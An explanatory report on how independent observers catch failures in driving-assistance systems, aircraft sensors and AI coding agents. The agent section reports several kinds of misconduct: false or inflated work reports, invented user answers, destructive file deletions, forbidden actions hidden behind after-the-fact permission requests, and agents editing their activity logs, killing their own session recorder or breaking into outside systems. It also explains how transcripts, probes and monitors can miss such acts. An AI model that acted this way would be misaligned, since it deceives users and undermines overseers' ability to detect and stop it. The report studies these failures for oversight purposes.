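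A driver supervising FSD sees the road independently of its cameras, so the driver can sometimes see a hazard that the cameras miss. But a driver who has no reason to doubt the system may be slow to take over, and a warning just before impact leaves no time to do so.

On 27 June 2024, Tesla submitted its report on a fatal crash that had happened on 28 November 2023. The next day, it began developing an update to degradation detection. Tesla estimated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. If that is right, the update would have made no difference in the other six.

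Tesla also announced in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data eliminates the effect of glare. When NHTSA published its findings in March 2026, it did not know when Tesla had released the update to degradation detection or which cars had it. NHTSA therefore could not judge how far the problem persisted on the road.

The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened while the system was in use. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it studied. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the agency is examining six further crashes that may be related.

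A separate audit concerns delays in reporting. A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes within days of learning about them. NHTSA wrote in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it had identified numerous Tesla reports about crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. The delay does not by itself prove a breach of the order, since the deadline runs from when the company learns of a crash.

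On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the visibility investigation to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. The number of vehicles covered rose from about 2.4 million to the 3,203,754 listed in NHTSA's opening notice. The latest official step on record is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July asking Tesla for more information. By then, the agency had neither closed the case nor obtained a recall.

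In one of the letter's 24 parts, NHTSA asks for an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Glare does not affect radar, so radar could reveal a vehicle that the cameras had missed. The document's title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it is weak evidence that radar would have prevented any of these crashes.

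### Waymo and the school buses

In Austin, Texas, the evidence came from stop-arm cameras on the city's school buses, which are independent of the vehicles they record. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. The cameras record vehicles that pass while the bus's stop arms are extended.

In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the Austin school district (Austin ISD) told the driverless-car company Waymo that its vehicles had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the school year began. One vehicle drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating while students were travelling to and from school.

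Five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place. The district reported an average of 1.5 violations a week, which implies that the school year was almost 13 weeks old. On that basis, the rate was about 1.3 a week before Waymo's letter and 2.3 a week after it. Five violations are too few to establish an increase, but there is no sign of the improvement Waymo had promised.

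The timing of the update may explain some of these incidents. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), so some vehicles may still have had the old software when they passed a bus.

The recall report describes a fault in judgement and priorities. Waymo's vehicles were designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that became widespread in mid-September changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a vehicle stopping or already stopped for a school bus could wrongly conclude that it was in the bus's way and drive on. The recall update made staying stopped a higher priority than getting out of the way.

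Waymo had detected the problem through its own monitoring before the district sent its letter. It identified an event on 22 September that had not led to a citation, and in October its engineers investigated a rise in the number of vehicles passing buses with extended stop arms. The company could therefore recognise at least some violations from its own data. It linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions. The 12 citations are not directly comparable with the district's 19, because Waymo counted only those it attributed to this fault.

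Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025. By then it had already updated all of them.

A month later, another Waymo vehicle passed a school bus for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo vehicle approached a bus that was picking up students on the other side of an undivided road. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were extended. The Waymo vehicle was the first to stop.

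The vehicle then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. No crash occurred.

The vehicle had stopped and sent the right question to a human assistant, who gave the wrong answer, so this was not simply a failure of perception. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant answered wrongly, and its account does not describe what the assistant could see. If the assistant was looking at images from the vehicle's own cameras, a poor view could have affected both the vehicle and the assistant, whereas clear images would make the error the assistant's alone.

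The outcome also depended on how the vehicle used the answer. It could have stayed where it was until the stop arms retracted, whatever the assistant replied. A vehicle that waits like this might block a lane for a long time if it has misidentified a parked bus. But when two observers disagree about whether children may be crossing, wrongly driving on can do much more harm than wrongly waiting.

The recall may not have addressed this problem. Its main change was to stop vehicles from driving on to get out of a bus's way, but in January the vehicle drove on after a wrong answer. Waymo's vehicles could therefore have kept passing buses even if it completed the recall correctly.

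NHTSA is now investigating whether the remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency opened a recall query on 9 November. Most of the incidents it is reviewing happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating its vehicles.

Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This may reflect a real improvement. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and an authority acts on it, and school buses run much less during the summer holidays. A count of how often Waymo vehicles encountered stopped school buses, and how often they passed them, would be better evidence.

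### False satellite positions in aircraft

Nobody had tampered with the sensors in the road cases, but spoofed satellite signals have caused false safety warnings on passenger flights. A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and sounds an alarm if the aircraft is heading towards high terrain. The position usually comes from satellite navigation, so a false signal can make the system check the wrong part of the map.

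Dan Carey, an American Airlines captain, described one such case to the Wall Street Journal in 2024. In March of that year, his Boeing 777 was over Pakistan at 32,000 feet when a "pull up" alarm sounded. The crew could be certain that the warning was false because the aircraft was about 3,000 feet higher than the summit of Mount Everest.

A crew descending towards an airport at night would find it much harder to dismiss the same alarm. A false position could also place the aircraft over flat land or sea when a mountain is ahead, and the system might then give no map-based warning. Terrain warning systems have some protection because several of their older functions use a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly. But the altimeter measures only what is below the aircraft, so it gives little notice of a steep slope ahead.

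OPSGROUP, an association of pilots, dispatchers and other flight staff, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day in August. It also warned that false terrain alarms could occur long after an aircraft had left the affected area, and that repeated false alarms were reducing crews' trust in the system. Pilots who have learned to ignore these alarms may also ignore a real one.

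The laboratory tests of spoofing measured how far false signals could shift a position estimate under chosen conditions. The aviation cases add evidence that such signals reach aircraft in normal service and can affect a system that crews rely on as a last defence. A faulty sensor can also cause false readings in flight, as happened in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

### How investigators find their cases

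Investigators usually learn about a failure because it caused a crash or because someone filmed it. NHTSA's investigation of Cruise began with four incidents. Cruise had reported two of them, and the agency found the other two in public posts.

NHTSA later analysed a larger set of reports that Cruise had selected as relevant. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025) describes 2,759 reports, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five were collisions with pedestrians, and three of those caused injuries. The review could miss any conflict that Cruise's vehicles or staff had failed to recognise. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025, after the recall and after Cruise had ceased operations.

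Sources differ even on the number of injuries. Quinn Emanuel described the October 2023 collision as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise vehicle in more than five million miles of driving, but NHTSA counted three collisions with injuries. The figures may cover different periods or different kinds of driving.

A single accident also leaves the underlying rate very uncertain. Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles would be about 39% at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower rate. The accident fits the higher rate better but does not rule out the lower one.

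Crash reports don't show how often Tesla's degradation detection works. The nine known cases came to light because the cars crashed. If glare blinds the cameras on an empty road and the system gives no warning, the car may drive on without crashing, and nobody has a reason to file a report. Crash reports also leave out the times when the system gave a warning early enough for the driver to take over. Without both numbers, nobody can calculate the share of failures that the system misses.

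The school-bus counts depend on how many buses have cameras. Suppose that driverless cars illegally pass 20 school buses in each of two cities, and that all the buses in one city have cameras but only a tenth do in the other. The first city would record 20 violations and the second about 2. St-Pierre reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but these figures do not show that Waymo's vehicles behave worse in Austin, because the cities may differ in camera coverage, in how many Waymo vehicles they have, and in how often those vehicles meet a stopped bus.

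The filmed incidents do not give a violation rate for human drivers either. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo vehicle did, so the problem is not limited to driverless cars. To find out which drivers do it more often, investigators would need to know how many vehicles of each kind came upon a stopped bus and how many waited, including on streets where nobody was filming.

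## Transcripts and logs of software agents

The system that runs a software agent can record every run, including runs that seem to go well. The fullest record is a transcript, which contains the agent's instructions, its commands, the results its tools returned and often its written reasoning. A user who reads only the agent's final report sees very little of this.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to convert a set of software tests to a new format. The agent could not convert one of the tests, so it deleted that test. It noted the deletion in its reasoning, but its report to the user listed the tests as converted, with a green tick. A reader can detect the false claim from the transcript alone.

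### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR, which evaluates AI systems, collects cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 in June 2026. The collection began as part of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

METR took 21 of the incidents from the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Another 18 came from METR's own tests of what models can do, and companies shared the last two anonymously. METR believes that most of the 24 publicly reported incidents happened in real use. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

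Each incident has one grade for overreach and one for deception. METR (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a restricted environment. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to the user. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers behaviour within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers resistance to an active investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the incidents within each tier.

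In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs. It concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if someone had applied it.

The catalogue doesn't show how often such incidents happen. METR picked its own 18 cases from tests that had produced more than 100 cheating solutions, and it picked them because they were interesting. The other 26 depended on what developers chose to disclose. Nearly half of the whole catalogue comes from Anthropic's safety reports, so a company that publishes more will look worse. The finding about erased logs has a similar weakness, because an agent that successfully erased its log would be the least likely to appear in the catalogue.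 METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

### Incidents since the catalogue

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in its cybersecurity tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The agents had open internet access, and the institute had disabled some of their safety filters, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that one agent responded to a challenge by editing its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

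AISI detected the incident despite the edit because its monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving its systems. The institute stopped the test and contained the incident within about an hour. In a later analysis, AISI (2026) reported that the incident had caused no real-world harm.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It describes how the agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research carried out the investigation.

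Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes that recent incidents left a lot of evidence in reasoning, logs and other records, and that current agents still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehavior. However, early detection doesn't always lead to a quick response. In an OpenAI incident that Rein cites, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

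*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark run in which an agent killed the process that was recording its own session. The agent may have been trying to free computing resources, a common motive for harmful actions late in long runs. Enough evidence survived for the researchers to discover what it had done.

METR's finding still holds for the known incidents, because no agent has effectively erased the evidence. But agents have now altered some evidence and shut down at least one recorder, so the finding is a poor reason to assume that logs will stay intact. Rein recommends treating everything an agent writes as untrusted and protecting the systems that record it as critical security equipment.

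### Overselling in real coding sessions

Zhang and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organisation, looked for less dramatic misconduct, such as overselling, in 8,600 real coding sessions. An agent oversells if it leads the user to believe its work is better, more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. Some of the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and the rest came from Transluce's own work.

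The researchers counted a case as severe if the misconduct was blatant and persistent, the transcript contained evidence of malicious intent, or the consequences were serious. In one severe case, an agent had to interview the user about a software project, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. The user found out only by asking where the answers had come from.

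Claude Opus 5 judged the transcripts. While developing its instructions, the researchers had a second model argue for an innocent explanation of every case flagged as severe, to reduce false accusations. The results for severe overselling were:

| Source of sessions | Sessions judged | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 1.8% (about 86 sessions) |
| Transluce | 3,627 | 0.1% (about 4 sessions) |

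The rate in SWE-chat was many times higher, but the study can't show why, because the two groups differed in users, tasks and models. An average of the two rates would mostly reflect how many sessions came from each source.

Both rates leave out many misleading reports. The judge had instructions not to count honest mistakes as severe, and it had trouble with omissions. A judge can catch a false statement by looking for the event that contradicts it, but to catch an omission it has to check the whole transcript for something the agent should have mentioned or done.

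### More than a third of work reports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, also used SWE-chat but set a much lower threshold. They called a claim unfaithful if the agent's own records contradicted or did not support it. Of 435 randomly sampled work reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

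This is compatible with Zhang's 1.8%, because Zhang counted only severe cases. An unfaithful claim can be an honest mistake, and an unsupported claim can turn out to be true. In many of these reports, the agents had edited the files and passed the tests they mentioned, but claimed more than those tests could establish.

To find out what kinds of errors agents make, the researchers studied a separate set of 339 claims. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted the claims into eleven types in four groups:

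| Group | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported that all changes were in place, but parts of the page still used the old text boxes |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 items on a to-do list that had 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented a guess about why a program played no sound as an established fact |
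| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a new version was running well, based on a check of the old one |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one group. The most common single type, with 110 claims, was reporting work as complete when a required part was missing. These shares may not apply to all unfaithful claims, because the set includes only errors that a user noticed. Users can easily see that a feature still doesn't work, but they are less likely to question a plausible explanation of why it failed.

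Yang and colleagues also built an automatic detector, FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the records that came before it. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims, and the published rates correspond to these counts:

| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Unfaithful claims missed | False alarms |
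|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 |
| Simple request | 289 | 195 | 78 |

Telling the model what kinds of errors to check for reduced missed claims by about two thirds and nearly halved false alarms. But the researchers used the same records to decide which claims were unfaithful, and excluded claims that the records could not settle. The detector's accuracy therefore applies only where the records contain the answer. If a tool had returned a false result, an agent that repeated it would have passed.

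### Mistakes that tests expose, and harm that they miss

Rahman and colleagues studied the mistakes agents make during long tasks, before they write any report. They collected 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. The researchers counted an agent as having recovered if it still completed the task.

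Agents recovered in only 30.5% of the runs with a mistake. Those repairing software completed the task 72% of the time, although they had overlooked the mistake while reasoning in 76% of cases. Agents working in the terminal usually noticed their mistakes but completed the task only 19% of the time.

This is probably because software comes with tests. Suppose an agent makes a faulty change to a program and believes it is correct. When it runs the tests, one fails, and the error message points to the faulty line. The agent fixes the line, and the next test confirms the repair, so the agent recovers without finding the mistake through its own reasoning. An agent in a terminal may realise that something has gone wrong but have no such test to guide the repair or confirm that it worked.

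Rahman and colleagues call this contrast directional because it rests on smaller samples than their main results. The terminal tasks may also have been harder to rescue for other reasons. Still, the explanation fits the theory of corrupt signals, since a test gives the agent a check on its work that doesn't depend on its own judgement.

Tests help only with what they check. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the task as solved. A safety audit of all the runs found 65 unsafe actions, most of which destroyed files, data or databases. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible.

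In 97% of these 65 cases, the agent did not acknowledge any risk, so a monitor that relied on the agent to mention a danger would have caught about 2 of them. A keyword scan missed 77%, or about 50. A scan can find a command that deletes files, but it can't distinguish temporary files from the only copy of someone's work. It also misses harmful commands that contain none of its keywords.

These figures are less certain than they look. The two AI judges disagreed more about safety than about most other questions. The paper also describes the keyword scan as the step that proposed actions for the judges to review, but it doesn't explain how the audit found the actions the scan missed.

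Reading the whole transcript does not guarantee finding the problem either. In 84% of failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct. Six general-purpose models tried to find the first mistake in each failed run, and the best of them succeeded in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. Scout, a much smaller model trained for this task, did better. Yang and colleagues got good results from a newer model, but their task was probably easier. A report contains specific claims to check, whereas the first mistake could be anywhere in a run of up to 200 steps.

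### Signals inside the model

Transcripts contain only what the agent wrote and what its tools returned. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) looked for evidence in the model's internal state, the numbers it computes while processing text. They used probes, simple formulas that convert those numbers into a score. Researchers fit a probe on past runs with known outcomes, then test whether it gives higher scores to new runs that will end in a violation.

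The test tasks came in pairs that differed in one fact, such as whether a policy allowed the agent to grant someone access to a system. A probe therefore couldn't succeed just by recognising a risky type of action. Simulated tools logged what the agent did, so the researchers could identify violations without relying on the agent's own report.

The scores use the same 0.5-to-1 scale as the measurement-tampering tests:

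| When the probe reads the internal state | What it predicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the agent learns whether the action is allowed | A later violation | 0.58 |
| After the agent's reasoning, just before it acts | A violation | 0.94 |
| Just before the agent writes its report | A false report about a violation | 0.75 |

The probe was barely better than guessing at first, but very accurate once the agent was about to act. At that point it flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7% to 14% of authorised actions of the same kinds.

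Monitors that read only text did about as well as probes. Just before the action, a language model that read the agent's reasoning scored slightly higher than the probe. For false reports, probes had no overall advantage in the planned comparisons. The probe's advantage was clearest when the researchers told agents not to mention permissions in their reasoning. It then scored 0.16 higher than the monitor, although the uncertainty interval ran from 0.01 to 0.28. Probes may therefore be most useful against agents that conceal their reasoning.

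### Asking permission afterwards

Fayyazi and colleagues also found transcripts in which some agents took a forbidden action and then asked for permission as if they had not yet done it. When the approver refused, the agent told the user that it could not complete the task because it lacked permission. Neither the approver nor the user learned from the agent that the action had already succeeded.

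Among 1,081 violations by agents that had read the relevant rule, 70% of those followed by such a request ended in a false report, compared with 8% of the others. Part of this gap reflects differences between models. The two rates imply an odds ratio of about 27, but the ratio fell to 7.0 when the researchers compared only cases with the same model and type of task. Muse Glimmer gave false reports about 70% of the time with or without such a request. For Gemma 4 and gpt-oss, such requests were rare, but false reports were 11 to 23 times as common after them.

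Agents' ignorance of their own actions doesn't explain these false reports well. When the researchers showed agents a true log of their actions before they wrote the report, the share of false reports after such requests fell only from 80% to 71%.

Results for one set of tasks may not carry over to another. Gemma 4 gave false reports after 5% of its violations here, but after more than half of its judged violations in Unfinished-Bench.

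Probes require access to a model's internal computations. Outside researchers have this access for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but companies generally give customers of proprietary models only the text. All four models in the probe experiments had open weights. For four older proprietary models, Fayyazi and colleagues had to rely on transcripts of simulated customer service. The agents in these transcripts made 227 forbidden changes to customers' records and 667 permitted ones. They first made a false statement that seemed to justify the change in 26% of the forbidden cases and none of the permitted ones. Developers can run probes on their own proprietary models, but outsiders then have to trust the developer's account of the results.

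### What each record can miss

Different records can show different parts of a violation. Suppose an agent grants a contractor access to a database without approval, then asks for permission, is refused, and reports that it could not grant the access. The final report is false, but the transcript contains the command and the later request, so a reader who notices their order can see what happened. Checking the database shows that the contractor has access, but not what the agent told the user. A probe might indicate that the agent recognised the action as forbidden, but it can't confirm that the command worked.

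| Record | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | The agent's own account, in a form people will read | Anything the agent omits, misstates or does not know |
| Full transcript | The order of actions, the tool results and often the reasoning | Hidden reasoning, actions outside the recorder's reach, false tool results, and details a reader overlooks |
| Environment check | The actual state of files, accounts or other systems | Anything nobody thought to check, and changes the agent reversed before the check |
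| Internal state | Evidence of what the agent is about to do or report | Violations the agent does not recognise, and cases unlike those used to fit the probe |

An agent's confession should be grouped with its final report, because the agent writes both. The study of overclaimed reviews instead used transcripts to find the unread files.

Environment checks provide the most direct evidence of harm, but only for the systems they cover. The benchmark's checks confirmed that the agent with the full disk had finished its task, but nobody had written a check for the deleted experiment. Comparing the disk before and after the run would have shown the loss, though not whether the files mattered.

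Transcripts may also become less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If agents reveal less in their written reasoning, investigators will need to rely more on environment checks and internal states.

### Reporting and audit laws

Most of these records belong to developers and their customers, so outsiders often learn of an incident only if a company discloses it. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for systematic, independently led investigations whenever agents cause serious incidents, according to The Decoder.

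Three US states have made some disclosure mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report such incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

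A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A reporting deadline helps only if a company has recognised an incident, but an auditor with access to the logs could find one the company missed. Few false claims in ordinary coding sessions are likely to count as critical safety incidents, so users will still have to find most false claims themselves.

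## Engineering designs for independent observation

An auditor who reads an agent's logs can find a violation only after it has happened. In a chemical plant or an aircraft, that is often too late, so engineers add a second system that watches for danger and can intervene by itself. The protection it adds depends on what it shares with the first system, such as sensors, software, power or maintenance staff.

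### Separate channels for control and safety

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, which adapts it for refineries, chemical plants and similar sites. *Functional safety* (2016), the first part of IEC 61511, sets requirements for a "safety instrumented system", which brings a process to a safe state or keeps it there, while a control system runs the plant from day to day.

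Suppose the control system reads a level sensor and adjusts a pump to keep a tank from overflowing, and it fails once every 10 years. A separate safety system, with its own level sensor, computer and shut-off valve, fails to act in 1 of every 100 such cases. The tank then overflows about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose both systems use the same level sensor, and false readings from it cause a quarter of the control failures. In those cases the safety system also receives a normal reading and does nothing, so the tank overflows about once in 39 years. (All these figures are invented.)

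Older safety systems typically had no connection to the control system, but integrated designs are increasingly common, according to The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group. A few designs run the control and safety functions in the same unit. They keep some independence through separate input and output modules and, in some versions, separate processors of different designs. But the two functions may still share a rack, a network and the engineers' programming tools.

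These combined designs have third-party certificates under IEC 61508. A certificate shows that an assessor judged the design against the standard, which is weaker evidence than a measured failure rate. Measuring that rate at one plant is rarely practical because failures are so rare. The safety system in the example would need to act once a decade and would fail once in a thousand years.

### The Simplex arrangement

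Engineers can't yet fully verify realistic systems that include learned components, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes. The Simplex architecture lets them use such a system while a simpler one supervises it. The architecture began as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while the equipment was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

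*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the three parts of the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally operates the system but offers no guarantees. A simple controller, which may perform worse, guarantees safety. A decision module switches to the simple controller when the complex one's actions may become unsafe, and can switch back once the system is safe and stable.

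The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a delivery robot travels at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 3 metres to stop, so the simple controller must take over at least 3 metres from an obstacle. If engineers can guarantee only half that braking rate, it must take over at least 5 metres away, which leaves the complex controller less room to operate.

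*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to restrict the complex controller less. The system calculates the safe region for current conditions while the robot is running, and can choose among several simple controllers. It stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, and it protected a robot whose complex controller had learned by imitation.

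The decision module needs to know the state of the system, so a perception error can mislead it along with the complex controller. An extension called Perception Simplex therefore adds a second, simpler form of perception. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe a version for cars, in which a geometric program searches the lidar data for obstacles without trying to identify them. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

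$$y \ge kx+b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the program. With invented values of $k=0.01$ and $b=0.2$ metres, the program will detect an object half a metre tall from 30 metres away, but one only 0.3 metres tall, such as a person lying on the road, from 10 metres. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop within 30 metres from about 62 km/h, ignoring reaction time, but within 10 metres only from 36 km/h. The guarantee therefore holds only below a certain speed.

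Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned system's driving on an empty road and replayed it with an obstacle present. Each design had ten runs with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten with it in the next lane:

| Design | Runs with a collision, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
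|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With an independent checker | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With a checker that also uses the learned system's lane estimate | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The independent checker prevented every collision, but it stopped the car needlessly in nine of ten runs because it didn't know where the lanes were. Using the learned system's lane estimate prevented most of those stops but made the checker partly dependent on the system it was checking.

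Bansal and colleagues proved that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds despite this dependence if the lane estimate is correct and the lane estimate and obstacle detector do not rely on each other. The guarantee can fail if the checker uses information that the obstacle detector also depends on, because an error in that information could make both fail.

If lane and obstacle detection both fail, neither an independent checker nor one that uses lane estimates guarantees safety, but the independent checker is safer. Suppose each fault has a 50% chance of spreading to any component that uses the faulty output. The car's planner would then go wrong 50% of the time with the independent checker, 62.5% with the one that uses lane estimates, and 75% with no checker.

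The checker and the learned system also share the lidar and the brakes. The guarantee assumes that both work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover spoofed lidar or a pedestrian stepping into the road. In these tests, a single learned model produced both the lane estimate and the obstacle detections from the same sensor data. A disturbance might corrupt both outputs, even though neither depends on the other.

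### The second sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, which had a flight-control function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) appeared too high. In both accidents, a false reading from one sensor activated MCAS.

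Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack (AOA) sensors, one on each side. But according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, MCAS used only one at a time, switching sides between flights. An earlier version, on a US Air Force tanker, had used at least two. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked by email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures", but Boeing kept the design.

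These sensors are exposed to damage because they sit outside the aircraft near the nose. The committee cites a Bloomberg analysis that found at least 140 cases since the early 1990s of ground equipment or birds damaging the sensors on US aircraft.

Boeing relied on pilots to act as an independent check on MCAS and correct any unwanted activation. It assumed they would recognise the problem and respond within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten and judged the result catastrophic. On the Lion Air flight, however, the pilots depended partly on the same sensor as MCAS. Its false reading also set off a stall warning and produced false airspeed and altitude displays, which made the problem harder to diagnose.

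The aircraft also had an alert for disagreement between the two sensors. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), found that the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator, although Boeing had intended it to be standard. The second sensor therefore did not protect MCAS from a faulty reading, and on many aircraft the crew got no alert when the sensors disagreed.

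Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS when their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees, because two readings can't show which sensor is wrong. This is acceptable because MCAS is for conditions outside normal flight, such as an approaching stall. The comparison will still miss a smaller error in one sensor or similar errors in both. Boeing also limited MCAS so that it can activate only once each time the angle becomes high and must leave the pilots enough control to overcome it.

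The 737 MAX will get a third source of angle-of-attack data. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the MAX 10 received its certification in October 2026. According to the Federal Register (2025), new 737 MAX aircraft will legally need a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" or an equivalent one year after that certification, in October 2027, and every 737 MAX in operation will need one after three years, in October 2029. A synthetic system estimates the angle from other flight data, so damage to a sensor near the nose will not necessarily affect it in the same way. *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (Choi, 2026) reports that Boeing will make the system standard on new aircraft and offer a retrofit for those in service.

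### Common-cause failure

The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a replacement that a repair shop had miscalibrated. If the shop had repaired both sensors with the same faulty equipment, both could have given the same false reading. This would have been a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables two supposedly separate observers. The FAA required airlines to test both sensors on every aircraft before it returned to service, and the manufacturer's repair instructions now include a final independent check.

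Engineers often estimate the effect of shared faults with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each observer's failures has a cause that affects both observers, and that the rest are independent. If each observer misses a proportion $p$ of violations, the proportion that both miss is approximately

$$\beta p+\big[(1-\beta)p\big]^2$$

Suppose each observer misses 10% of violations. If the misses are independent, both miss $0.1\times0.1$, or 1%. If a tenth of the misses are shared, the result is

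$$0.1\times0.1+0.09\times0.09=0.0181$$

or 1.81%. The first term is the shared 1%, and the second is the chance that both observers miss a violation for separate reasons.

Adding a third observer that the shared cause also affects lowers the joint rate only to 1.07%. The rate can never fall below 1%, however many such observers engineers add. Shared faults matter even more when each observer is reliable. If each misses 1 violation in 1,000, two independent observers would both miss 1 in a million. If a tenth of each observer's misses came from a shared cause, both would miss about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

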